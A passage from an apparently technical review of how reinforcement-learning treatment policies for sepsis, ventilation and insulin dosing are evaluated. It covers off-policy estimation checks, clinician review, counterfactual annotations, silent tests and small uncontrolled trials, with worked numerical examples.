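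Spear and colleagues also describe balance as a test for hidden confounding. Poor balance shows that something is wrong, but the test can detect a confounder only if the confounder, or something that reveals it, is among the characteristics compared. Suppose the records in the invented example also include age, which is unrelated to the illness. The treated and untreated patients will have the same average age, but the estimate for never treating will still be wrong by 20 percentage points.

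### Coverage tests

A simple coverage test, which the AI Clinician team used in its reply to critics, counts how often doctors gave the policy's recommended treatment to patients in the same state. It can identify recommendations with hardly any data behind them, but it checks each decision separately rather than the whole recommended course of treatment.

Thin coverage can be spotted early from overall treatment counts. In the stroke registry, 58.9 per cent of patients received two anti-clotting drugs and 1.7 per cent received only one, a ratio of 35 to 1. Rhee cites another study in which the ratio between common and rare treatments reached 6,400 to 1. A policy that favours the rare treatments in such data will depend on very few patients.

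Hidden confounding can make thin coverage look ample. Suppose the doctors in the invented example had treated every severely ill patient. The records would show 1,100 treated patients and 900 untreated ones, all apparently alike, so coverage would look excellent by any count. But none of the untreated patients would be severely ill, so reweighting could not recover the 60 per cent mortality that severely ill patients would have without treatment.

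### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment can't affect but a hidden confounder might. Researchers run the whole evaluation on this outcome, and any apparent effect of the policy must be an error.

One choice would be whether a patient was in hospital in the previous year. In the invented example, suppose 60 per cent of the severely ill and 20 per cent of the others were, or 40 per cent overall. Among the untreated, who are mostly less ill, the share is only 24 per cent. The evaluation would therefore make it look as if never treating patients lowered the share with a past hospital stay from 40 to 24 per cent. A policy cannot affect earlier hospital stays, so the weights must have failed to make the groups alike.

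Adding the failed control to the patient's state may not help much. If the analyst estimates mortality separately for patients with and without a previous stay, and then combines the results, the estimated mortality for never treating rises from 15 to 16.6 per cent. This is still far below the true figure of 35 per cent, because a previous stay is only a rough sign of the hidden illness.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a control detects only the confounders it is related to. Last year's hospital stays, for example, may have nothing to do with mottled skin or a family's decision to stop treatment. Researchers can use several controls with different likely causes, but someone who knows the disease has to choose them.

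### E-values

An E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio below 1, researchers first take its reciprocal. A confounder associated with both the treatment and the outcome by risk ratios of at least E could produce the whole result, but not if both associations were weaker than E. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, uses the E-value of 1.46 from a 2025 vasopressin study as an example.

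In the invented example, treatment appears to multiply the risk of death by 45.5/15 = 3.03, which gives an E-value of 5.5. The hidden illness exceeds this value, even though it seems high, because the illness is nine times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones and multiplies the risk of death by six without treatment and by ten with it. An E-value is informative only when compared with an estimate of how strong the likely confounders are.

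The stroke study shows another way to misread an E-value. Its gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which Rhee treats as passing the check for outside confounding. E-values are calculated from risk ratios, but the gain is a difference in policy value, so Rhee divided it by its standard error and used the result as the logarithm of a risk ratio. An E-value of 18.37 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 9.4, which is an enormous effect, although the actual gain was 0.06 of a point on the disability scale.

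With this conversion, the E-value measures how precise the estimate is, not how large. Any effect, however small, would produce an E-value of 18 if its standard error were small enough. Rhee describes the conversion as approximate and non-standard, and correctly notes that the E-value failed to detect the problem. He attributes the failure to confounding in the reward, but the conversion alone is reason enough to disregard the figure.

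### Bounds under assumed confounding

Researchers can assume a limit on hidden confounding and calculate the range of values a result could still take, instead of asking how much confounding would overturn it. The limit is often expressed as Γ (gamma), the largest factor by which hidden information could change a patient's odds of receiving the treatment.

In the invented example, the recorded odds of treatment are 1 to 1. If Γ is 2, the real odds for any patient lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. The chance of going untreated is then between one-third and two-thirds, so an untreated patient's weight is between 1.5 and 3 instead of 2. To find the worst case for never treating, the analyst gives the 150 untreated patients who died the highest weight, while keeping the average weight over all 2,000 patients at 1. The worst-case death rate is (3 × 150) / 2,000, or 22.5 per cent.

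| Limit on confounding, Γ | Mortality if doctors treat nobody | Mortality if doctors treat everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 15% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 11–23% | 34–59% |
| 3 | 10–30% | 30–64% |
| 9 | 8–53% | 25–70% |
| True value | 35% | 27.5% |

Treating nobody looks better than treating everyone until Γ passes 3. The hidden illness corresponds to a Γ of 9, because it raises the odds of treatment from 1:1 to 9:1 in the severely ill. At that level, the ranges contain the true values but overlap too much to show which policy is better.

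Researchers cannot estimate Γ from the data, but they can justify a value by leaving a recorded factor such as lactate out of the model of doctors' decisions, seeing how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and arguing that no hidden factor is likely to matter more. That argument depends on medical knowledge, but others can at least examine and challenge it.

Long stays make the ranges much wider. If doctors choose each of two options half of the time, the highest possible weight after 18 decisions is Γ¹⁸ times the lowest. This ratio is 5.6 when Γ is 1.1 and almost 1,500 when Γ is 1.5. Bounds are therefore most useful for policies with few decisions, such as a single choice of when to start a drug.

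### Policies kept close to practice

Many researchers now improve coverage by restricting the treatments a policy can choose. The colitis policy could choose only among levels of herbal treatment found in the records, and Nanayakkara and colleagues used nine treatment combinations instead of 25. Keeping a policy close to what clinicians already do also limits the harm from hidden confounding, but it may not correct errors in the policy's evaluation.

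Suppose a policy in the invented example withholds treatment from a random tenth of patients and leaves the rest to the doctors. Its estimated mortality is 28.7 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for the doctors, so it looks like a modest and believable improvement. Its true mortality is 30.7 per cent. The harm is small because the policy rarely departs from the doctors' decisions, but anyone relying on the estimate would still choose the worse option.

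A policy can be close to the doctors' in the records and still do worse than the doctors. The estimated clinicians' policy in this example treats half of the patients at random, since they all look alike in the records. Every evaluation would put its mortality at 30.3 per cent, the same as the doctors'. In use, 31.3 per cent of patients would die, because the doctors had chosen whom to treat by looking at them, and the policy can't. A policy that defers should therefore leave the decision to the doctor at the bedside, who can see the illness, rather than copy the pattern in the records.

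## What clinician review can establish

Clinicians who read a patient's notes can notice things that a policy's input leaves out, such as mottled skin or a family's decision to stop treatment, so many researchers ask them to review learned policies. Their review may involve any of four tasks, each of which supports a different conclusion.

| Task | What reviewers see | How researchers score it | What a good result supports |
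|---|---|---|---|
| Judging acceptability | A case and the policy's recommendation | Share of recommendations that reviewers accept | The policy rarely does anything that alarms doctors |
| Choosing blind | A case and two unlabelled plans, one from the policy and one from the treating doctor | Share of cases in which reviewers prefer the policy's plan | Reviewers expect the policy's plans to work better |
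| Finding hazards | Dangerous situations that experts define in advance, or displays of the policy's behaviour | How often the policy makes a dangerous choice | The policy avoids the dangers that someone thought to look for |
| Informing off-policy evaluation | Influential records, or a case with a treatment the patient didn't get | Change in the estimate, or its error where the true value is known | The estimate depends less on faulty records or missing treatments |

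### Acceptable recommendations and blind choices

Asking reviewers whether a policy's recommendations are acceptable favours a policy that copies the doctors, because reviewers may reject anything they wouldn't do themselves. Measuring agreement with recorded doses has the same bias. The reviewers' reasons for rejecting a recommendation are more useful than the rejection rate. If a reviewer objects that the patient has heart failure, researchers can check her notes, but a reviewer who says "we don't do that here" may be rejecting a sound recommendation because it departs from habit.

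Reviewers also disagree with each other, and raw agreement can hide this. If two reviewers each accept 90 per cent of recommendations at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0, because the reviewers agree no more often than chance predicts.

Knowing the outcome affects ratings too. If the chart shows that a patient died, withholding norepinephrine at midnight looks like a mistake, even if it was reasonable given what her doctors knew. For a fair rating, the chart has to stop at the moment of the decision. (Trajectory inspection deliberately shows the whole course, because its purpose is to find faults in a simulator.)

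Hiding from reviewers which of two plans came from the policy removes one source of bias, their opinion of machines or of colleagues. The blinding can easily fail, though, because an oddly precise dose can reveal its source. The rebuilt AI Clinician recommended 848 millilitres of fluid for one patient, a figure no doctor would write on a chart, so researchers need to round both plans in the same way. They also need to report separately the cases in which the plans differ, since reviewers can't meaningfully choose between identical plans.

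Even perfect blinding leaves two problems. The treating doctor may have acted on something the chart doesn't show, and reviewers who have only the chart will find that doctor's plan odd and the policy's plan sensible. Reviewers may also share a mistaken belief. For example, the usual order of sepsis treatment rests on very low-certainty evidence, so a panel could always prefer the plan that follows that order and still be wrong about which plan saves more patients.

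### Hazard scenarios for the AI Clinician

Experts who can't say which dose is best may still agree that some doses are dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used this idea to test the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four situations in which a patient gets too little or too much treatment. They counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician chose the dangerous option in 984,269 recorded decisions from the Boston database.

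Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure, a rough guide to how full the circulation is. All pressures are in mm Hg.

| Patient's condition | Dangerous choice | Decisions with this condition | Doctors made the dangerous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor level | 118,869 | 2.5% |
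| Arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Arterial pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid level | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made significantly fewer dangerous choices than the doctors in three of the scenarios, but the difference was not significant in the third row of the table.

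Festor and colleagues then trained a new version. They subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a doctor's recorded decision matched one of the scenarios, so that the algorithm would learn to avoid such decisions. Doctors had made 21,489 dangerous choices in total, the original policy made 20,079, and the new one made 18,929, which is 12 per cent fewer than the doctors. (The doctors' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total, so there may be an arithmetic slip.)

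The rates for doctors raise doubts about the definitions. If doctors left very low blood pressure almost untreated more than half the time, either their care was very poor or many of those decisions were reasonable. Festor and colleagues found that doctors did this more often when the patient had less organ failure, low lactate and no sedation, and suggest that doctors tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. They also acknowledge that the data still included some patients at the end of life, and that some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure.

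A policy could therefore reduce its count by overtreating patients whom doctors were right to leave alone. For example, a policy could give every patient a low dose of vasopressor and a moderate amount of fluid at all times. This would put thousands of people on a drug they don't need, but the policy would never make any of the four dangerous choices, so its count would be zero, compared with 18,929 for the new AI Clinician.

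The retraining result is also limited because Festor and colleagues counted dangerous choices in the training data, using the same four scenarios they had penalised. A better test would use other patients and include hazards that the training didn't penalise. They mention one such hazard, giving fluid rapidly to people with heart failure.

They also argue that the extra safety reduced performance only slightly, citing estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the new one and 0 for the doctors. If survival and death still earned +100 and −100, as in the original study, a value of 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died. The recorded death rate in the original Boston data was 22.5 per cent, so these estimates are a poor basis for the argument.

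### Counterfactual audits

A counterfactual audit changes one fact about a patient and checks whether the policy's dose moves in the right direction. Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao ran one for sepsis in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, presented at the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium in November 2026. They set a patient's lactate to each of 15 levels, from 2 standard deviations below average to 5 above, and held it constant over the whole period the policy uses. Sepsis guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment, so Ren and Liao expected treatment to increase as lactate rose.

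They audited two policies. The first, a Medical Decision Transformer, bases its choices partly on the sequence of earlier treatments. As lactate rose to moderate and high levels, this policy cut treatment to about 15 per cent below the starting level, then partly restored it at extreme levels. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was −0.67. The second policy, which Ren and Liao had built with several safeguards, increased treatment at every step up in lactate, by about 10 per cent in total, and the correlation was +1.

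Ren and Liao attribute the falling dose to the comfort-care patients mentioned earlier, whose lactate is often very high when doctors withdraw treatment. This explanation is plausible, but the audit doesn't test it, as retraining the policy without those patients would.

The audit takes few resources, needs no estimate of the policy's value, and found a fault that would raise the policy's score on a measure of how well it imitates doctors. But almost no patient has lactate that stays 5 standard deviations above average while everything else remains unchanged, so a policy's response to such a patient may not matter. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the change, so a policy that raised the dose by a thousandth at each step would score +1, as would one that raised it to a lethal level.

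An audit by clinicians can only check whether a policy follows rules that doctors already accept. If a policy had discovered that some patients with high lactate do better with less vasopressor, it would fail the audit.

### Inspection of ventilator policies

Clinicians can also look for faults without a list of hazards. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, used inspection as the last of several filters on policies for ventilating patients with severe COVID-19. The policies set the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open at the end of each breath (PEEP). The data came from 1,118 admissions to Dutch intensive care units.

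The team trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each, for a total of 138,240. One policy always chose the setting with the highest predicted return, and the other could move each setting by only one level at a time. The team narrowed down the policies as follows.

1. An off-policy estimate that combines importance weights with a model of returns left 17,182 policies.
2. The reward combined short-term goals, such as good oxygen levels, with final outcomes such as survival. The team used six different balances between the two and tested each policy on the five it hadn't trained on. This left 9,635 policies.
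3. The team took the best 100 forward for clinical inspection.

One model shows why the team wanted the last step. It ranked in the top tenth and all its scores were positive, but it predicted unusually low returns for combining an oxygen concentration of 80 to 100 per cent with a PEEP of 10 to 14, so a policy based on it would rarely recommend that combination. A likely reason is that doctors turn the oxygen up that far mainly for patients who are doing badly, and the model treated the setting as a cause of their deaths. Roggeveen and colleagues say this bias could rule the model out for clinical use.

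This is a good example of what clinicians can find by inspecting policies, but it doesn't show how reliably they find it. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 policies the clinicians rejected or how often they agreed.

The team also shows clinicians delta-Q, which is the model's predicted return for the policy's setting minus its predicted return for the doctor's setting, and treats large values as a sign that care could improve. But both predictions come from the model being checked. If it predicts too low a return for high oxygen, delta-Q will be large whenever a doctor uses high oxygen.

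### Records that drive an estimate

Clinicians can also help improve an off-policy estimate. According to *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021), experts can explain how the data came about, run experiments to answer questions that can't be answered from the records, supply information that makes an estimate more precise, and warn of broken assumptions such as hidden confounding.

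Nobody can check every record, so researchers need to choose which ones to show. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, select the records that affect the estimate most. The influence of record j is the change in the estimate when they remove it:

Iⱼ = V(without j) − V(with all records)

In the five-patient example of importance sampling, the weighted estimate was 0.67. Removing patient A would change it to 0, removing patient B would change it to 1, and removing any of the other three would leave it the same. A reviewer with time to read only two charts should therefore read A's and B's.

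For fitted Q evaluation, a record is a single decision and what followed it. Refitting the model thousands of times, leaving out one record each time, would take too long, so Gottesman and colleagues derived formulas that give the exact effect of removing a record for two kinds of value model. They flag a record if removing it changes the estimate by more than 5 per cent. A flagged record doesn't need a reviewer if it leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's treatment, because the data then can't support an evaluation, regardless of a doctor's opinion of the record.

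The method was tried on the records of 346 intensive care patients with low blood pressure. The policy recommended whatever doctors had most often done in the 50 most similar cases. The method flagged six of the 6,863 recorded decisions, and an intensive care specialist helped interpret them.

- One patient's blood pressure dropped sharply for a single reading and nobody treated it. The patient was alert and had normal urine output, so the specialist concluded that the reading was an error or a harmless dip. This one record changed the estimate by 29 per cent. After the team replaced the reading with the previous normal value, its influence fell below the threshold.
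- Another patient suddenly became less conscious as blood pressure fell, but treatment appeared only in the next time step. The specialist suspected a wrong time stamp. The team moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, and the method no longer flagged the record.

No confidence interval would have identified the one blood pressure reading that mattered so much. The second correction is less certain, because if dividing the records into time windows caused the delay, many other patients' records will have the same fault, and correcting one patient's record won't fix the estimate.

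Influence analysis finds errors concentrated in a few records. A hidden confounder such as mottled skin slightly affects hundreds of records, so none stands out. An estimate with no influential records can therefore still be badly biased. Reviewers could also introduce bias by correcting only the records that count against a policy they like. Researchers can prevent this by not showing reviewers whether each record raises or lowers the estimate.

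### Expert guesses about untried treatments

Some policies recommend treatments that few similar patients received. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) proposes asking clinicians for counterfactual annotations, which are estimates of what would probably have happened if a patient had received a different treatment. The clinicians don't need to see the policy, so they are less likely to favour it than if they rated its advice.

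Adding the annotations to the data as new patients gives wrong answers. Suppose half the patients are young and survive with or without a drug, and the other half are old and die either way, so survival is 50 per cent under every policy. The data contain one patient of each kind, both untreated, and a doctor correctly notes that the young patient would also have survived with the drug. If this note is added as a third patient, two out of three survive, and a policy of treating the young appears to have 67 per cent survival.

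Tang and Wiens avoid this by splitting each patient's single share of the data between the recorded outcome and the annotations. The young patient's two entries count for half each, so young patients still make up half of the data. The importance weights must also change, because the data now include information about treatments that doctors didn't give. The average share of information about each treatment, counting both real outcomes and annotations, replaces the clinicians' policy in the denominator.

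The formula is simplest when clinicians annotate every alternative and all the entries have equal shares. One patient's contribution to a single-decision estimate is then

π(a|s) × outcome + Σ π(ã|s) × annotation

where a is the treatment the patient received and the sum covers every other treatment ã. Suppose a woman survived without norepinephrine, and a doctor gives her a 90 per cent chance of surviving with it. If the policy gives the drug with a probability of 0.8, she contributes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. The clinicians' policy has disappeared from the calculation, and so have the enormous weights.

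For a series of decisions, a clinician making an annotation has to predict the patient's return if the learned policy made every later decision. Clinicians can hardly do that for a policy they have never seen, and would more naturally assume that usual care continued. Tang and Wiens therefore tested both kinds of annotation in a sepsis simulator, with 50 datasets of 1,000 patients each. They generated the annotations by computer, so no clinicians took part.

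| Method | Typical error | ESS | Rank correlation with true value | Correctly rated better or worse than the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 77 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Annotations added as new patients | 0.128 | 207 | 0.09 | 50% |
| New weights, perfect annotations | 0.013 | 994 | 0.995 | 96% |
| New weights, annotations assume usual care | 0.070 | 994 | 0.96 | 87% |
| The same, corrected with a model of the records | 0.028 | 994 | 0.98 | 90% |

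The error was about five times as large with annotations that assumed usual care as with perfect annotations, but the effective sample size stayed at 994. A high effective sample size therefore does not show that the annotations are right. With the uncorrected annotations, the method rated 22 per cent of the policies that were worse than the simulated doctors as at least as good as them. Correcting the annotations helped, but on real records the correction would come from a model limited by the same sparse data that made annotations necessary.

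Random error in the annotations had little effect on the estimates, even when it was large compared with the range of returns, because it averages out over many annotations. A bias that doctors share remains however many annotations are collected. If every doctor overestimates a treatment's return by ten points, and annotations supply 90 per cent of the information about it, the estimate for a policy that always gives that treatment will be nine points too high.

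The workload is another obstacle. With 25 dose combinations, 500 patients and ten decisions per patient, a complete set would be 120,000 annotations. Tang and Wiens suggest using a model to fill in missing annotations, and recommend the whole method only for policies that have already passed every check on past records.

### Protection against wrong annotations

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) examines how to use annotations that may be wrong. It starts from the doubly robust estimate, which corrects a value model's predictions with weighted real outcomes. It compares adding annotations to the value model, to the correction, or to both, and finds that adding them only to the value model is safest.

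In the earlier doubly robust example, doctors gave a drug to 40 of 100 similar patients and 32 of those 40 survived, so the true survival rate with the drug was 80 per cent. If annotators wrongly predict that only 60 per cent of the other 60 patients would have survived with the drug, averaging the real outcomes and the annotations gives an estimated survival rate of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68.

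If researchers treat the annotations as outcomes, their final estimate is 0.68. If they use the annotations only in the value model, the correction still compares the model's predictions with the recorded outcomes of the 40 treated patients. The model predicts 27.2 survivors among them, but the records show 32. Each patient has a weight of 2.5, so the estimate becomes 0.68 + 2.5 × 4.8/100 = 0.80, which is correct.

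This protection requires an accurate estimate of the clinicians' policy and some real patients who received the treatment. If doctors never gave the drug, there would be no patient outcomes to use in correcting the 60 per cent prediction, and its error would remain in the result. So the method can't correct wrong annotations about treatments that doctors never tried, which is where researchers would most need annotations.

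Mandyam and colleagues also tested the method on real records of potassium treatment. They used the treatment pattern for patients without kidney disease to evaluate the pattern for patients with it, and could check the estimate against the second group's real results. OpenAI's o1, a language model, supplied the annotations. With 100 annotations, the recommended method had the lowest error of the methods tested, and the version that treats annotations as outcomes had the highest. Both this test and the theory cover only single decisions.

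*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) extended this to sodium and compared five language models. It used each model to predict a patient's laboratory result after a different dose, then converted the prediction into a reward with a fixed formula. Laboratory results are easier to predict than survival, and researchers can check the models' accuracy on doses that patients received. The five models performed similarly.

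The annotations helped most when the two treatment patterns were very different, and the benefit levelled off as the team added more annotations. When the team split patients by sex, the patterns were nearly identical and the error was already close to zero. Because the team had to estimate both policies from limited data, it used the value model alone, without the correction from real outcomes. Any bias in the language models would therefore carry over into the estimate.

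Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which annotations are worth buying. They use the safer method from *CANDOR*, in which biased annotations don't bias the estimate but can make it noisier, since a worse value model leaves more for a few heavily weighted patients to correct. For one treatment considered alone, the first annotation doesn't increase the error if

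ε² ≤ (1 − μ) × ((n + 1)σ²/n − Δ)

Here ε is the annotator's bias, μ is the probability that doctors give the treatment, and n is the number of similar patients who received it. σ² is the variance of real outcomes, and Δ is the extra variance of the annotations.

Suppose doctors give a treatment 10 per cent of the time, five similar patients in the data received it, and its true survival rate is 80 per cent. If annotations vary as much as real outcomes (Δ = 0), the first annotation improves the estimate even if the annotator is 40 points too pessimistic. But adding more can make the estimate worse. If the annotator is 20 points too pessimistic, then under the same theory three annotations would be best, and 13 or more would be worse than none.

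In their tests, the best allocation reduced the mean squared error by 21 per cent in a simulated clinical task and 11 per cent in an education task, compared with using no annotations. The typical error therefore fell by only about 11 and 6 per cent. To choose an allocation well, researchers also need to know each annotator's bias. They can measure it for treatments that patients received, but must assume it is similar for other treatments.

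### How advice changes what doctors prescribe

Seeing a policy's advice may change a reviewer's mind. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in 86 intensive care doctors, who each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 written cases. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with a list of the patient characteristics that had influenced it most.

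| Information shown | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are relative to doctors who saw no advice, and count both increases and decreases. Two groups of doctors would differ somewhat by chance, so advice didn't cause all of each change. The effect was statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses, and the explanation had no measurable additional effect.

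Advice to give a lower dose than doctors would otherwise have given also made their prescriptions more alike. Advice to give a higher dose made them more varied, presumably because only some doctors followed it. Nagendran and colleagues describe this variation but don't report a kappa.

Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who gave higher ratings followed the explained advice no more closely than those who gave lower ones. A questionnaire asking clinicians whether a system is useful is therefore weak evidence about its effect on treatment.

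These results also cast doubt on acceptability ratings. A reviewer who sees the policy's dose of 200 millilitres per hour before deciding may find it reasonable partly because it is on the screen. Researchers can reduce this effect by asking reviewers to choose a dose before showing them the policy's.

The experiment couldn't show whether the advice improved care, since nobody knew the right doses. A larger one, *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), assessed the quality of decisions by having 228 critical care physicians each work through six cases with AI information in one of three designs. The physicians' decisions moved towards the AI's advice, but the quality of those decisions did not change significantly. Physicians found it easier to improve on poor advice when the system presented it directly, with fewer options.

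Off-policy estimates and most clinician reviews assess a policy as if doctors would follow it exactly. If a doctor plans 100 millilitres an hour, sees a recommendation of 200 and prescribes 150, the patient gets a treatment that neither the doctor nor the policy would have chosen alone. Doctors may also miss the policy's mistakes. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of skin problems in which only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners rejected wrong advice from an AI system.

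## Prospective testing: from silent running to randomised trials

The evaluations described so far use simulated patients or patients whose treatment is over. Prospective testing runs a policy on patients who are still in hospital. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends first hiding the policy's advice from doctors, then letting them see it in limited use, and only then running a controlled study.

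| Stage | What researchers measure | Possible harm | Reasons to stop | Question the records left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent test | Delays, missing inputs, implausible advice, agreement with doctors | None from the advice, because the treating doctors don't see it; a breach of privacy | The policy often lacks its inputs or recommends doses outside agreed limits | Can a hospital supply the policy's inputs in time for each decision? |
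| Supervised use in a few patients | How often doctors follow the advice, why they reject it, short-term results | A bad dose that the doctor fails to catch | A serious event that the advice may have caused, or many rejections on safety grounds | Can doctors use the advice without obvious harm? |
| Randomised trial | Difference in outcomes between groups formed by chance | Worse outcomes in one group, including harms too rare to show up earlier | An independent committee sees clear harm in the accumulating results | Does using the policy improve outcomes on average? |

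### Silent tests

Suppose a nurse takes blood from the woman with pneumonia at 3:40 a.m., and the laboratory reports a lactate of 4.8 at 4:25. If the database files the result under the time of the sample, a policy tested on the records can use the 4.8 in its 4:00 decision. At the bedside it would have only the midnight result of 2.1, and might recommend a lower dose. A silent test logs which value the policy used and when the newer one arrived, so researchers can count how often the policy lacks a result that the records would have given it.

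Silent running can also reveal that a policy needs inputs the hospital rarely measures, or gives advice no doctor would follow. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) notes that a live system needs real-time access to every variable it uses, which may be harder to arrange than it sounds.

*Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* (Theilen, Huhle and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest silent test in preparation for the kinds of policy discussed here. The team trained its policy, which recommends ventilator settings, by conservative Q-learning on 10,057 stays from three public intensive care databases. The availability of inputs already differed among those databases. Driving pressure (the pressure that inflates the lungs with each breath) was recorded for at least 99 per cent of patients in two of them, but for only 61 per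 cent in the third.

The team plans to enrol 530 patients in Germany, Spain and Poland. The main outcome will be the share of time that the doctors' settings fall within the recommended ranges.

That share depends on how wide the ranges are. In the training data, PEEP (the pressure between breaths) averaged 6.6 with a standard deviation of 2.6, so a system that recommended 5 to 8 for everybody would often match the doctors without considering the patient. Comparing IntelliLung with a fixed recommendation like this would show how much of its agreement comes from adjusting to individuals.

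Theilen and colleagues set no level of agreement that counts as success, and they say full agreement is not desirable, since doctors often depart from guidelines. They describe the study as technical and operational validation and say it can't establish an effect on patients' outcomes.

This is because every outcome in a silent test results from the doctors' treatment. Researchers could use the new records, which have more reliable timestamps, for off-policy evaluation, but coverage and hidden confounding would be as much of a problem as before. The IntelliLung team also plans to compare deaths and ventilator-free days between patients with high and low agreement. The same analysis made VentPilot look good, and it has the same weakness here, although Theilen and colleagues call it hypothesis-generating.

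The AI Clinician has reached this stage too. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* is a registered test in two British hospital trusts with an estimated 15 patients. If none of the 15 received dangerous advice, the true proportion could still be as high as 18 per cent, because at that rate a group of 15 would include no such patient about one time in 20. If none of 530 patients did, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent.

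Both studies exclude patients whom doctors expect to die very soon, and the Imperial study also excludes those for whom doctors have ruled out treatments such as vasopressors. These exclusions avoid confusing comfort care with undertreatment. In ordinary use, though, someone would have to keep the system off for these patients.

### RL-DITR: from a patient model to 16 patients

One learned policy has gone through nearly all the stages before a controlled trial. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, describe RL-DITR, which sets insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They developed it in Shanghai from the records of 12,981 patients. A patient model predicts glucose at seven times of day, and a second part chooses doses. The team trained the second part both to earn high rewards from the patient model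 and to imitate doctors, which kept its doses close to ordinary practice.

| Step | Patients | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose prediction, a day ahead | Past records | Recorded glucose | Average error of 2.13 mmol/L, or 2.28 in the external test |
| Doses for past cases | 40 | Doses chosen by an expert panel | Average error of 1.18 units; junior doctors 1.46, intermediate 1.27, senior 0.95 |
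| Blind choice between two plans | 45 | The treating doctors' plans | Experts preferred the RL-DITR plan 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% on a second review |
| Bedside review | 20 | No other treatment | Doctors adopted 77.5% of the plans by the second review |
| Five days of treatment | 16 | No other treatment | Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |

The patient model is fairly rough. Its average error in predicting glucose was 2.13 mmol/L, about a third of the width of the target range, which Wang and colleagues define as 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. The correlation between predicted and actual glucose was 0.70, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variation.

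Senior doctors came closer to the panel's doses than RL-DITR did, but when the experts chose blind, they preferred RL-DITR's plans to those of board-certified endocrinologists (specialists in hormones and diabetes). In separate ratings of the same cases, they scored both sets of plans similarly for effectiveness, safety and acceptability. All of these results are expert opinion about doses, so they have the same limits as clinician review.

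At the bedside, doctors initially found about 70 per cent of the plans acceptable, and they adopted more of them when they reviewed plans again at least two weeks later. Wang and colleagues plausibly interpret the increase as growing trust, but trust can grow even if the advice doesn't improve.

In the last step, doctors adopted 90.2 per cent of the recommendations. The time patients' glucose spent in the target range rose from 61.4 per cent in the first 24 hours to 85.5 per cent in the last 24, while the time below it hardly changed (1.2 and 1.3 per cent). Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning glucose so low that staff had to intervene, but with only 16 patients, the risk could still be as high as about 17 per cent.

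The trial of RL-DITR had no control group. Its registration, Fudan University's *Insulin Titration System Based on Deep Learning*, lists a single group of 16 patients who all received the system's doses. Hospitals admit patients like these because their glucose is too high, then adjust their insulin every day. Their glucose would therefore have fallen under any competent doctor, and the trial can't separate that fall from any extra benefit of RL-DITR.

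### A related system against senior doctors

No controlled trial of RL-DITR seems to have followed. The same research group ran a trial of a different system, iNCDSS, which is easy to mistake for a trial of RL-DITR because it also lasted five days and tested insulin advice from a system trained on hospital records.

iNCDSS doesn't use reinforcement learning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, built it with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict insulin doses in the records of 3,275 patients. They too ran a small study without a control group. In 23 patients treated for about a week, daily glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L, a bigger drop than with RL-DITR. So a fall of this size is no evidence that reinforcement learning added anything.

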